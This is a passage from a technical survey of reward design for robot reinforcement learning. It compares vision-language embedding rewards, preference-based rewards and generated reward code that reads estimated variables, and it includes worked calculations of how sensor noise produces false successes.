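The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the vector moves. At α = 0 the vector stays where it is, and the formula reduces to the plain cosine because ‖**s** − **g**‖² equals 2 − 2(**s** · **g**) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts.

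Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the effect. Let **b** = (0.8, −0.6) and **g** = (0.8, 0.6). The vectors for the two sentences have the same first entry, which stands for "humanoid robot", and differ in the second, which stands for "kneeling". Projecting an image's vector onto L replaces its first entry with 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged. Image A is a clear picture of a robot halfway to its knees, with **s** = (1, 0). Image B shows the robot fully on its knees, but rendered so crudely that it hardly looks like a robot, with **s** = (0, 1).

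| α | Reward for A (halfway, clear picture) | Reward for B (kneeling, crude picture) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The plain cosine gives a higher score to the robot that is only halfway down, because its picture looks more like a robot. Regularisation at half strength is enough to reverse the order. The example also shows the danger of full regularisation (α = 1), where the reward no longer depends on whether the picture contains a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues can't be sure that the step between two sentences captures everything relevant, so they tune α and find that intermediate values usually work best.

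To check a reward without training a policy on it, they had a person label images as kneeling or not kneeling and calculated the correlation ρ between the labels and the CLIP reward. For tasks of this type, the EPIC distance, a standard measure of how far apart two reward functions are, equals √((1 − ρ)/2). Regularisation brought the CLIP reward closer to the human labels, and it helped small CLIP models more than large ones. The main humanoid results did not use regularisation. On the three poses that the humanoid failed to learn properly, it brought no improvement, and high values of the regularisation strength α made the results worse.

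### Eight poses from eight sentences

The humanoid is a jointed figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its one standard task is standing up, and the reward depends on the height of its centre of mass. Rocamonde and colleagues added seven more poses, wrote one sentence for each, and kept the first wording they tried. Training took 10 million steps. One of the authors then watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the figure held the pose for at least half the time.

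Kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits all reached 100%. Hands on hips reached 64%, while standing on one leg and crossing the arms stayed at 0%. Ratings from a single person who is also an author would be weak evidence for a borderline pose, but this matters less for a pose as easy to recognize as the splits.

The failures probably have different causes. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. A humanoid with crossed arms or hands on hips looks much like one that is standing normally, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish these poses. A program that reads joint angles would easily distinguish them, provided someone had worked out which angles to check.

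Rocamonde and colleagues trained the kneeling task with four CLIP models of different sizes. Policies trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, while the policy trained with the largest model then publicly available succeeded in 100% of attempts. Agreement with human labels had improved smoothly with model size, so it could not be used to predict the size at which the policy would suddenly start to work. They expected later models to remove most of the limitations they had found, but warned that a reward will still be wrong if the sentence describing the task leaves out something the person wanted.

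Baumli and colleagues found a similar trend with a different version of the reward. Their system compares the image with the goal sentence and also with the sentences for other goals, and turns the similarities into a probability:

p = exp(**s** · **g** / τ) / Σ exp(**s** · **g′** / τ)

The sum runs over the goal and a fixed set of alternatives g′, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the formula separates them. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so an image that vaguely matches every sentence gives a reward of 0. As the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, their yes-or-no classifications became more accurate, and agents trained on those classifications scored higher on the simulator's measure of success.

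An agent trained on a flawed reward can exploit the flaws, so that its reward rises while its real performance falls. Baumli and colleagues saw a steady gap between the two measures, but they did not see performance fall as reward rose within their training budget. They also found that describing the result ("Screenshot of [TASK] on Android") worked better than giving a command when the goal was to open a named app on an emulated Android phone. They think this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what is in a picture.

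### RL-VLM-F: comparing two images

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, keep the camera images but replace the similarity score. They object that reward code usually requires the environment's source code and exact state, and that it scales poorly to objects such as cloth, where the points a program must track can change from one folding task to the next. They also find CLIP scores noisy. CLIP's training on captioned pictures does not ensure that its score rises steadily as a drawer opens. The score also depends heavily on the task's wording and on how closely the images resemble CLIP's training images.

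Asking a larger vision-language model for a score between 0 and 1 is not much better. In the drawer task, the model probably gave most of the images a score of 0, and the reward network trained on those scores always returned 0, however far the drawer had moved.

RL-VLM-F instead has a vision-language model compare images. The policy starts out acting at random, and the system stores images as it acts. Every few thousand steps, the system draws random pairs of these images and sends each pair to the model, which was Gemini Pro for most tasks. The system first asks the model what each image shows and whether the two differ in how well they achieve the goal. It then sends the model's answer back and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the model cannot tell. The system discards pairs labelled −1. Only the description of the goal changes between tasks.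 When Wang and colleagues merged the two requests into one, success fell on three of the four tasks they tried.

The labels train a small network r that scores one image at a time. To get from comparisons to scores, Wang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that image 1 is better than image 0 as

P(1 ≻ 0) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

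where r₀ and r₁ are the network's scores for the two images. Training minimises the average of the following loss, in which y is the label:

loss = −[ y log P(1 ≻ 0) + (1 − y) log P(0 ≻ 1) ]

Suppose the network scores image 1 one point higher than image 0, so P(1 ≻ 0) is 0.73. If the vision-language model also preferred image 1, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If it preferred image 0, the loss is 1.31 and training pulls them back together more strongly. A single wrong label does limited damage because the network has to fit thousands of comparisons at once. Wang and colleagues used at most 20,000 comparisons for each robot-arm task and 500 for the cloth task, where they used GPT-4V and ran into its usage quota.

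After each round of labels, the system uses the updated network to recalculate the reward for every stored step. The large model never scores individual steps, which keeps the computation manageable.

Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. They compared it with CLIP similarity, similarity from the newer model BLIP-2, and direct scores from the same vision-language model. RL-VLM-F did best on all seven. The CLIP and BLIP-2 rewards solved only the pole-balancing task.

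They also trained policies on comparisons computed from the simulator's own reward, to estimate how well the method could do with perfect labels. RL-VLM-F matched or beat this version on every task except the cloth task. It did better on the sweeping task, perhaps because its reward didn't assume a particular way of doing the task. The human-written reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for sweeping it.

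The labels were far from perfect, but in every task the model gave more right answers than wrong ones, and it did best when one image was much closer to the goal than the other. The learned reward had many small peaks over the course of a successful demonstration, but in two of the three tasks Wang and colleagues plotted, it was highest when the robot had made the most progress.

RL-VLM-F explicitly assumes that a person or model can judge success from a single image or a sequence of images. Its experiments used single images. A drawer task easily meets this assumption, but a task that depends on how hard the gripper squeezes may not.

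### What the early experiments took from the simulator

Both projects present image rewards as a way to avoid exact state, yet their experiments relied on changes to the simulator. Rocamonde and colleagues gave the humanoid and its background more realistic textures, and replaced a camera that followed the figure with a fixed one angled slightly down at it. With the original textures and camera, kneeling succeeded in 36% of attempts. The new textures alone raised this to 91%, and changing the camera as well raised it to 100%. Textures mattered even more in a simpler task, driving a small car up a hill, which the policy learned only after the hill and car had realistic textures.

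These changes are weaker evidence about real robots than they seem. A real room already has realistic textures, and moving a camera is easy. CLIP worked poorly on the original scenes because they didn't look like photographs, which is a problem with using image rewards in simulators.

Rocamonde and colleagues also removed the standard pole-balancing task's rule that an attempt ends when the pole falls, so that the policy would have to learn from CLIP's scoring of the images. Under that rule, any reward that is always positive would teach the policy to balance, whatever the images show, because longer attempts collect more reward.

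RL-VLM-F used a convenience that is harder to reproduce. In the three tasks with a robot arm, the simulator made the arm transparent in the images so that the vision-language model would focus on the drawer, ball or cube. Wang and colleagues reply that a real robot could instead use inpainting, software that removes an object from an image and fills in a plausible background. Other robotics projects have removed arms this way. The reply is reasonable, but they did not test inpainting with their reward. The simulator can render what is behind the arm, while inpainting software would have to guess, and when the gripper covers the cube, the hidden part is what the reward is supposed to measure.

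They also started the gripper close to the object and adjusted the camera so the object was near the centre of the picture. Both steps are possible on a real robot, but someone has to do them for each task.

The simulator contributed most to the policies, which received exact state in all seven tasks while the rewards were computed from images. For the robot arm, the policy received 39 numbers, including the positions and orientations of the objects. The cloth policy received the positions of 64 points sampled from the mesh, even though Wang and colleagues regard such points as a poor basis for reward code. The policies had the same inputs whichever reward was used to train them, so the ranking of the rewards is fair. But none of these experiments shows a robot learning from a camera alone. To use one of these policies on a physical arm, an engineer would need estimated state or a student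 policy, just as with reward code.

These demonstrations date from 2023 and 2024 and used the models available then. Members of the same group have since applied RL-VLM-F's comparisons to recordings from a real robot.

### Embedding rewards in 2026

The plain CLIP score remains a poor measure of progress, even though better vision-language models are now available. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 pairs of images from each of ten tasks and asked whether the second image was closer to the goal than the first. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in 82% of cases on average, ranging from 70% to 91% across tasks. CLIP averaged 51%, where guessing would give 50%. On the drawer-opening task, CLIP was right only 7% of the time, which suggests that its score usually fell as the drawer opened.

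CLIP did better as a training reward in the same paper than this would suggest. The best policies it produced reached 100% on the pole, the rope and the ball, 67% on sweeping, 33% on the drawer and 0% on the glass of water. Wang and colleagues had found that it solved only the pole. Chen and colleagues report the best saved policy from each run, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, offer a partial explanation of CLIP's trouble. They took images of five robot-arm tasks from three camera positions and plotted their CLIP vectors. Images from the same camera clustered together, whatever the task, so a score based on these vectors can respond more to the viewpoint than to the robot's progress. They then retrained the image network on 500 pictures taken from several angles, using a method that separates the scene's contents from the camera's position,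 and the vectors clustered by task instead.

MARVL then splits the task into stages and applies a projection, similar to goal-baseline regularisation, to both images and text. For each stage, it takes the direction from the starting image to a picture of the stage's goal and shrinks the parts of the current image's vector that point elsewhere. It also measures how high the score gets during the first 10,000 steps, when the robot achieves little, and suppresses later scores that don't exceed that level.

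MARVL matched a hand-written dense reward computed from simulator state on two of eight tasks, and outperformed it on pushing an object and opening a door. But MARVL's reward also depends on the simulator, because Zhou and colleagues add the image score to a reward of 1 for completing the task, which the simulator detects. Their policies also take state as input, and all of the experiments took place in simulation.

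Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, stay closer to the original method. They use a small CLIP model without retraining it, and instead of a baseline sentence they use the first image of the attempt:

Φ(s) = 0.7 × sim(image, goal sentence) − 0.3 × sim(image, first image)

Here sim is cosine similarity. The second term lowers the score of a scene that still looks the way it did at the start. Another formula turns Φ into a reward, with a bonus that grows smoothly as the task nears completion.

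Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Φ rises as a task progresses. They took frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion from each of six successful attempts in ManiSkill, which gave 18 steps forward. Φ produced a positive reward on 13 of them, or 72%. It scored the finished task higher than the start in all six attempts, but rose at every step in only two. An alternative method, in which a vision-language model described each frame and the description was compared with the goal, got 12 of the 18 steps right, one fewer than Φ. CLIP was much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 2 seconds for the descriptions.

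Small objects caused the most trouble. In a task that involves pushing a peg into a hole, the peg is about 2 centimetres across and covers roughly 7 pixels of the image CLIP receives. CLIP divides the image into squares 32 pixels wide, so the whole peg can fit inside one square.

The "Zero" in Reward-Zero refers to the absence of hand-written rewards, but the training experiments add the method's signal to such rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained one learner with the usual dense reward and another with the same reward plus Reward-Zero. On the task they describe most fully, a four-legged robot walking to a target, the second learner improved faster and succeeded more often. They leave training with only language embeddings to future work.

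Even at 5 milliseconds per frame, scoring the humanoid's 10 million training steps one frame at a time would take about 14 hours. At the same speed, the 8 billion steps behind each final policy in Text2Touch would take about 15 months, not counting the time to render the images. Processing frames in large batches on several graphics processors shortens this considerably, and Rocamonde and colleagues used four. Scoring fewer frames also helps, and Zhang and colleagues normally called Reward-Zero only once every 25 steps. An embedding reward is therefore practical for training runs of ordinary length but poorly suited to the fastest simulators.

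### Comparisons, progress and success questions

Much of the newer work on image rewards uses models that can answer questions about pictures. VLM-AR3L extends RL-VLM-F by adding a second reward network, which estimates whether the later of two images is an improvement. At each step, the network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, in both orders. The resulting reward, which Chen and colleagues call a relative reward, is +1 if both answers indicate progress, −1 if both indicate a setback, and 0 if they conflict or the network is unsure. The policy receives the average of this reward and an ordinary image score.

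A small test called RingWorld shows why the addition matters. The agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. No score for single images can reward this, because the score would have to rise throughout each lap, but the lap starts and ends at the same place. When Chen and colleagues trained an agent on single-image scores, it failed, while the relative reward worked.

Their hardest tasks are in the video game Minecraft. The policy there also sees only the first-person picture, so these experiments avoid one of the main shortcuts in the earlier work. The table gives the success rate of the best saved policies, averaged over three training runs.

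| Reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, from game state | 99% | 38% | 67% | 58% |
| CLIP similarity | 59% | 37% | 40% | 2% |
| RL-VLM-F | 53% | 50% | 47% | 29% |
| VLM-AR3L | 85% | 95% | 70% | 52% |

Each figure comes from only 15 test attempts, and the results for RL-VLM-F varied widely between runs. VLM-AR3L still has a large advantage in milking a cow, and it is ahead of the two older image rewards on all four tasks. On the six tasks outside Minecraft, VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both reached 100%. For those tasks, Chen and colleagues kept simplifications from earlier work. The policies took state as input, and in the robot-arm tasks the gripper started near the object with the camera pointed at it.

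Simulator state can also supply training labels for image rewards. *Rewarding DINO* trains a network on 24 simulated tasks whose existing reward functions use exact state variables. The network learns to rank two moments from the same task in the same order as the state-based reward. It uses two camera views, which reduces the chance that something blocks the object. On new recordings of those tasks, it ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by a moderate amount. Once trained, the network needs only camera images and a sentence describing the task.

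Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, do something similar on a larger scale with a model that reasons in words about video before estimating progress. For its simulated training videos, they calculated the correct progress from the distance between gripper and object and the distance between object and goal. Recordings of real robots don't include those distances, so for these they used the order of the frames. A designer who uses such a model gets a reward that needs no state, because the model's developers already used state to train it.

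Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, think that vision-language models are poorly suited to estimating progress. Their method, VLMeg, instead asks the model a single yes-or-no question, whether the robot has completed the task, because these models learned to answer questions. Even this question is difficult without an example of success for comparison. In a test on closing a tap, the model's accuracy was 42% without an example and 100% with one.

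VLMeg gets the example from a video-generating model, which starts from the first camera image and produces a short video of the task being done successfully. A small network compares the robot's real images with the end of this video. If none of them is close, the system records a failure without querying the vision-language model. Otherwise, it queries that model about only the closest image. Since early attempts almost never succeed, a second reward encourages the robot to follow the video.

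The choice of image matters because the position of the robot's arm can affect whether the model recognises success, the same problem that led Wang and colleagues to make their robot transparent. The model recognised all successful attempts at closing the tap when the arm was in a similar position to the one in the example, but only 20% when it was in a different position. Picking a suitable frame avoids this problem without a simulator, and Liu and colleagues used the method on a physical arm as well as in 12 simulated tasks. However, the method now needs more than a picture and a sentence, because adapting the video generator requires a few videos of an expert doing each task.

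## The case for reward code that reads estimated variables

Reward code does not have to get its variables from a simulator. Perception software can estimate the cube's position from a camera image and pass the estimate to the same program. With ψ(s) for the picture of state s, as before, g for the perception software and f for the reward program, the reward is

R(s) = f(g(ψ(s)))

Like an embedding reward, a reward computed from estimated variables is the same for any two scenes that look identical. But the perception software produces named quantities in physical units, such as the cube's position, which an engineer can print and check with a ruler. If the robot learns the wrong behaviour, the engineer can find out whether the software estimated the position wrongly or the reward code combined correct estimates badly.

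The drawback is that every variable contains some error, and someone has to set up perception software for each kind of object.

### From an instruction to a motion

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built an early system of this kind at Google DeepMind. GPT-4 first expands the instruction into a description of the motion, following a template that people wrote for each type of robot. For "make robot dog stand up on two feet", the description includes a torso pitched up by 90 degrees and front feet 0.7 metres off the ground. A second prompt then asks GPT-4 to turn the description into calls to prepared functions. For lifting an apple with a real arm, the resulting code had three calls, shown here with simplified names:

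```
distance_term(gripper, apple)
height_term(apple, target = 0.5)
steady_motion_term()
```

These lines reward the gripper for being close to the apple, the apple for being at a height of 0.5 metres, and the arm for moving steadily. Each call adds a term to a sum of penalties:

R(s, a) = −[ w₁n₁(r₁(s, a, p₁)) + w₂n₂(r₂(s, a, p₂)) + … ]

Here r is a residual, a quantity that equals zero when that part of the task is done. The function n turns the residual into a penalty, w is the weight of the term, and p is its target. If the apple is at 0.1 metres and the target is 0.5, the residual is −0.4, and a squared penalty with a weight of 1 subtracts 0.16 from the reward. GPT-4 chooses the terms, targets and weights, but people wrote the residuals, so it has less freedom than in Eureka, where it writes the whole formula.

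Yu and colleagues used a planner, MuJoCo MPC, instead of training a policy. The planner searches in simulation for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over a short period. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner searches again from the robot's new state. The reward code therefore runs for as long as the robot is working, whereas Eureka's runs only during training. On a physical robot, the planner needs continual updates of the state, which only sensors can provide.

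In simulation, the system reliably completed 90% of 17 tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot hand, while a system that combined ready-made skills completed 50%. The intermediate description helped GPT-4 include all the necessary steps. Without it, GPT-4 often wrote code that rewarded an open drawer but didn't reward the hand for approaching the handle.

For the physical robot, Yu and colleagues had to estimate where objects were. They used F-VLM, an open-vocabulary detector, which can find an object from its name without a fixed list of categories. F-VLM outlined the object in the camera image, and other software turned the depth measurements inside the outline into a cloud of points and discarded stray background points. It then fitted the smallest rectangle around the points as seen from above, and used the highest and lowest points to extend the rectangle into a three-dimensional box.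 An AprilTag, a printed pattern that cameras can locate accurately, gave the position and tilt of the table. The system copied the box and table into a simulation, where the planner evaluated the reward.

In ten attempts at each task, the robot picked up an apple seven times, picked up a Rubik's cube seven times, and opened a drawer eight times. These samples are small, and seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. Still, the results show that an estimate as crude as a box can be enough for a reward, at least for compact objects whose exact shape matters little.

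### Programs that check images

A reward program can also interpret camera images directly. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write such programs. They considered it too slow to query a vision-language model throughout training, and they were concerned that its answers vary and that nobody can verify them. Their method, VLM-CaR, therefore uses the model only before training, to write the programs.

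GPT-4 receives the first image of a task and writes a script that locates the agent. It then receives an image of the finished task, infers the task, lists the relevant objects and divides the task into subtasks. For each subtask, it writes one program to find the objects and another to check whether the subtask is complete.

In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the programs identified objects by colour and number of corners. A red shape with three corners was the agent, a yellow shape with more than four was the key, and a yellow rectangle was the door. The programs counted the key as collected if its shape disappeared, and the door as open if its outline had changed from nearly square to a narrower rectangle.

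Venuto and colleagues tested the programs on two recordings of an expert and 100 recordings of random behaviour. Each subtask had to register as complete in both expert recordings and in no more than a small percentage of the random ones. The random recordings were needed because a program that always reports success would pass the expert test. If a program failed, GPT-4 tried again. Most programs passed after six or fewer failed attempts, but one that had to find an M-shaped block took 11. This check partly replaces Eureka's fitness function without reading simulator state, although someone has to supply the expert recordings.

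They evaluated the rewards in three simulated settings:

- In MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds, they added a bonus for each completed subtask to the environment's own reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to solve a difficult key-and-door level that it could not solve with the environment's reward alone.
- In Panda-Gym, a simulated arm pushes or slides a block towards a target. GPT-4's reward was (d₀ − d)/d₀, where d₀ is the starting distance in the image and d is the current distance. A block that started 80 pixels away and is now 20 pixels away earns 0.75. Agents generally succeeded more often with this reward than with the environment's own.
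- In CLIPort, a set of tasks such as putting blocks in bowls, they trained no new policies. They scored four existing policies, from random to expert. The reward separated all four when the task was to gather blocks into a square, but gave the best two similar scores on the other two tasks.

These scenes had plain colours and simple shapes. Venuto and colleagues report trouble with shadows, overlapping objects and low resolution, and with a simulator whose robot is almost the same colour as the objects it handles. They also had to assemble GPT-4's scripts into a single reward function by hand. Some of the shortcuts would fail on a real table, where a hand passing in front of a key would also make it disappear from the image. A learned detector such as F-VLM is an obvious replacement for the colour rules, and the programs could compute with the positions it returns.

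### Rewards over numbered keypoints

The quaternion mistake in Eureka's hand-rotation program suggests that language models can use positions more easily than orientations. In *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*, Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025) avoid rotations by describing each object with several keypoints, which are fixed points on its surface. Three or more points that don't lie on a line determine a rigid object's position and orientation. A program can therefore turn a shoe by specifying where its heel and toe should end up.

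Their system, IKER, works as follows:

1. People film each object from all sides, and software builds a three-dimensional model from the video. The model can be reused in other scenes.
2. FoundationPose, a pose-estimation network, finds each object in the current scene. The system places keypoints at the ends of movable objects and across the surfaces of fixed ones, and prints their numbers on the camera image.
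3. GPT-4o receives this image, the instruction and the code from earlier steps. It decides which object to move and writes Python that calculates a target position for each of the object's keypoints.
4. The system rebuilds the scene in a simulator and trains a policy there, which takes about five minutes.
5. The policy controls the real arm while FoundationPose tracks the object. GPT-4o then looks at a new image and either writes the next reward or declares the task finished.

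To put a left shoe beside a right one, for example, GPT-4o's code could calculate target positions by adding 10 centimetres sideways to the position of each keypoint on the right shoe. A standard formula then rewards moving the gripper towards the object and the keypoints towards their targets, with a bonus once the keypoints' average distance from their targets has stayed below a threshold for several steps. It also penalises faults such as dropping the object or pressing too hard.

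Patel and colleagues compared this with code that specified the object's target as a position and three rotation angles. They also had people specify the targets in both formats. The table shows successes out of ten attempts on a real arm.

| Task | GPT-4o, keypoints | GPT-4o, position and angles | Person, keypoints | Person, position and angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe on a rack | 7 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
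| Push a shoe beside its pair | 6 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Push a book | 6 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Reposition a book on a shelf | 7 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

Keypoints worked about as well as position and angles when a person set the targets, so both formats gave the learner enough information. Keypoints helped because GPT-4o could use them correctly. With position and angles, it succeeded only in simple cases that didn't require turning the object. The simulation results show the same pattern. Over 1,280 attempts per task, success rates were 68% to 86% with GPT-4o's keypoint rewards and 27% to 37% with its rewards that used angles.

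An attempt counted as a success if the keypoints were within 5 centimetres of their targets on average, which is twice the tolerance in ManiSkill's cube task. Longer tasks were harder. In ten attempts to push a box aside and then place two shoes on a rack, the robot completed the first step eight times, the first two steps five times and all three steps four times. Most failures came from differences between simulated and real grasps or from GPT-4o's choice of keypoints. Patel and colleagues also mention errors in perception and in the reconstructed scene.

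IKER combines estimated and exact state. The simulated scene is built from estimated poses, but during training the reward reads the exact positions of objects in that scene. An error in the first estimate puts the simulated shoe in the wrong place, but the reward doesn't fluctuate between frames as it would with live estimates. Patel and colleagues also varied object positions, friction and other properties during training. On the real arm, this raised success from 5 to 8 out of 10 for placing a shoe and from 2 to 7 out of 10 for pushing one.

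### Rewards computed on a physical robot

Other systems compute the reward from camera images of the real robot, without rebuilding the scene. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting*, describe one called KAGI. GPT-4o does not write the program here. It receives a view from above with a grid and candidate keypoints drawn on it, and a side view with numbered height lines, and selects a series of waypoints for the gripper. A fixed formula then rewards the robot for approaching the next waypoint:

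r = 0.5 × (1 − tanh(0.02 × (d − 100)))

where d is the distance in pixels. The reward is about 0.02 at 200 pixels, 0.5 at 100 pixels and 0.98 at the waypoint itself. If a separate vision-language model judges that the robot has completed the task, the reward is 1 instead.

The robot began with a policy trained on demonstrations and then practised for 30,000 steps. The table compares KAGI with the same training using only the completion judgement, with 20 attempts per task.

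| Task | Completion judgement only | KAGI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncover a cube hidden by a cloth | 80% | 80% |
| Sweep almonds across a tray | 70% | 80% |
| Put a spatula on a plate | 45% | 65% |
| Stack two cubes | 25% | 45% |

A difference of 10 percentage points here is only two attempts. The advantage was larger when Lee and colleagues cut the number of demonstrations to a fifth and extended practice to 45,000 steps. KAGI then reached 75%, 80%, 60% and 40%, compared with 50%, 55%, 30% and 15% for the completion judgement alone.

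*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses reward code to guide a real robot arm without further training. It starts with a trained policy that produces each movement by gradually refining random noise. A vision-language model writes a reward function for each stage of the task in terms of three-dimensional keypoints, which the system computes from segmented camera images and depth measurements. The code must be differentiable so that the system can calculate how a small change in the planned movement would change the reward, and push each refinement towards movements that score higher.

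On familiar tasks of placing fruit on plates, the steered policy averaged 69%, 19 percentage points above the original. When a mug new to the policy replaced one of the fruits, the original scored 0% and the steered policy 40%. These scores include half credit for grasping the right object. As in Language to Rewards, the reward code runs while the robot operates.

### How a small error becomes a false success

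Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, tested programs that control a simulated two-armed robot. The same program succeeded in 63% of attempts when it computed object poses from three colour cameras and 83% when it used exact simulator state. A bad measurement in a control program sends the arm to the wrong place. In a reward program, it would instead teach the policy something false, and the harm would depend on how the program uses the measurement.

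Suppose a cube task counts as complete when the cube is within 2 centimetres of the goal. The cube is actually 3 centimetres away. In each frame, the estimated distance equals the true distance plus a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A false success requires an error of −1 centimetre or less:

P(false success in one frame) = P(Z ≤ −1) ≈ 0.16

where Z is a standard normal variable. If the errors in different frames are independent, the probability of at least one false success in 50 frames is

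1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.9998

If the attempt ends with a reward the first time success is reported, a robot that leaves the cube 3 centimetres from the goal will almost always get the reward.

A simple remedy is to require success in five consecutive frames. The probability that five given frames are all false successes is 0.159⁵, or about 0.0001. Such a run could start at 46 places in 50 frames, so the probability of at least one is at most 46 × 0.0001, which is less than 0.5%. The rule rarely rejects real successes. A cube 1 centimetre from the goal passes the test in 84% of frames and is over 99% likely to pass five times in a row within 50 frames.

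The remedy works only if the errors change from frame to frame. If someone has bumped the camera, or measured its position wrongly, every estimate may be off in the same direction. The next table includes a constant error that makes the cube seem closer to the goal than it is.

| Constant error towards the goal | False success in one frame | Five in a row within 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0.4% |
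| 1 cm | 50% | 55% |
| 2 cm | 84% | Over 99% |

Averaging has the same weakness. The average of 25 independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres, which would make a false success extremely unlikely if there were no constant error. With a constant error of 2 centimetres, the average would vary just as little, but around 1 centimetre instead of 3. Only an independent measurement can reveal this, for example by placing the cube at a known spot and comparing the estimate with a ruler. Real errors are usually neither fully independent nor constant, because neighbouring frames share the same lighting and viewpoint, so five frames provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

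Smooth distance terms are also safer than thresholds when the variables are estimated. In GPT-4's cube program from Text2Reward, a gripper holding the cube 3 centimetres from the goal already receives about 2.10, and a false success raises this only to 2.25, so the learner gains little from the mistake. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the same mistake would raise the reward from 0 to 1. Neither form corrects a constant error in the estimates.

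Designers have used other safeguards. VLS advances to the next stage only when the reward rises above one threshold, and strengthens its correction only when the reward falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap keeps noise around a single value from making the system switch back and forth. Lee and colleagues found that KAGI's completion judgement became less accurate with fewer demonstrations. They asked whether the task was complete in four wordings and gave the full reward only if all four answers were yes, to reduce false positives, which they say reinforcement-learning algorithms often exploit. The four answers can still share a mistake because they depend on the same image, as can five frames from a misplaced camera.

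*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes real-robot rewards based on the outline and bounding box of a detected object. The researchers removed recordings with mislabelled objects or faulty sensor readings. People can clean recorded data this way, but a robot that practises unattended may collect a lot of false reward before anyone notices.

### Variables that cameras don't supply

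Better calibration doesn't help when the sensors don't measure the variable. A camera can show a gripper touching a cube, but it does not measure how hard the gripper is squeezing. It also cannot locate an object hidden behind another one. Cloth is difficult even when nothing is in front of it, because its folds hide parts of the surface.

These gaps account for many of the failures in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where perception and contact errors made up 62% of the failures they classified. In one case, the program misidentified a dartboard as a headset, and in another, the gripper closed on the hem of a shirt and the cloth slipped out. Hu and colleagues describe contact with soft objects as inherently hard to represent, so a more accurate camera would solve only part of the problem.

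Defenders of estimated variables can reply that designers could add sensors. The touch-sensitive fingertips in Text2Touch detect contact, and a force sensor in the wrist would measure load. More cameras leave fewer objects hidden, and IKER used four fixed cameras and one on the arm. Software can also store earlier measurements, as Hu and colleagues' programs do by keeping an object's last measured pose when the arm blocks the view. The programs then measure again with a wrist camera before a precise movement. The stored pose becomes wrong if the object moves while hidden, for example if a cube slips while the gripper covers it.

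Another reply is that a task may not need the variable that is hard to estimate. In 80% of attempts, KAGI's robot uncovered a cube hidden by a cloth, although no part of the reward measured the cloth's shape. The reward only guided the gripper along a path and checked whether the task was complete. For folding a shirt, however, a designer would have to choose measurable points, such as the corners, and track them as the cloth folds over. Lee and colleagues leave better tracking of objects and hidden points to future work.

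Each addition makes the approach less general. IKER needs a video showing every movable object from all sides. Hu and colleagues relied on camera settings, object sizes and robot models that came with the simulated benchmark. They call this a major limitation, because people would have to measure them all for a real robot. An embedding reward needs none of this preparation. The extra work is easiest to justify when a robot will handle the same few objects many times and a mistake of a centimetre matters.

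### Observations that are already symbolic

Some environments supply named variables without any perception software. An Android phone can provide the contents of the screen as XML, structured text that lists the buttons, labels and other elements. Baumli and colleagues used CLIP to score screenshots from an emulated phone, but a program can read the text of a timer directly from the XML. A deployed agent can get the same text, so it is not privileged simulator state, and it is not an estimate because the program reads it directly.

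*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses this format for reward code. It works from demonstrations and doesn't need a sentence describing the task. A language model compares states from successful recordings with states from other recordings, and writes programs that should give higher rewards to the states from successful recordings. A search keeps the programs that best separate the two groups, and the model revises them using the states they misclassified. On the Android tasks, the model receives the screen image and the XML while it writes the code, but the finished reward function takes only the XML.

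With 8 to 12 demonstrations of each of three tasks in a clock app, the programs learned to separate successful from unsuccessful examples perfectly. That test was fairly easy because the unsuccessful examples came from other apps, such as the calculator. A program could do well by recognising the clock app, without checking that the timer had the right setting. Sapora and colleagues also trained agents on clock tasks. The success rate stayed within a few percentage points of 70% throughout training, whether the agents used the generated reward or the true one, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much agents can learn from the generated reward.

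GRACE's results in BabyAI, a grid world, are more informative. Each cell of the grid comes as three numbers that encode an object's type, its colour and details such as whether a door is locked. With eight expert recordings per task, agents did as well with GRACE's rewards as with the environment's true reward on most of the levels in the main comparison. On a new level that involved opening a matching door, agents reached 35% with GRACE's reward and 79% with the true one.

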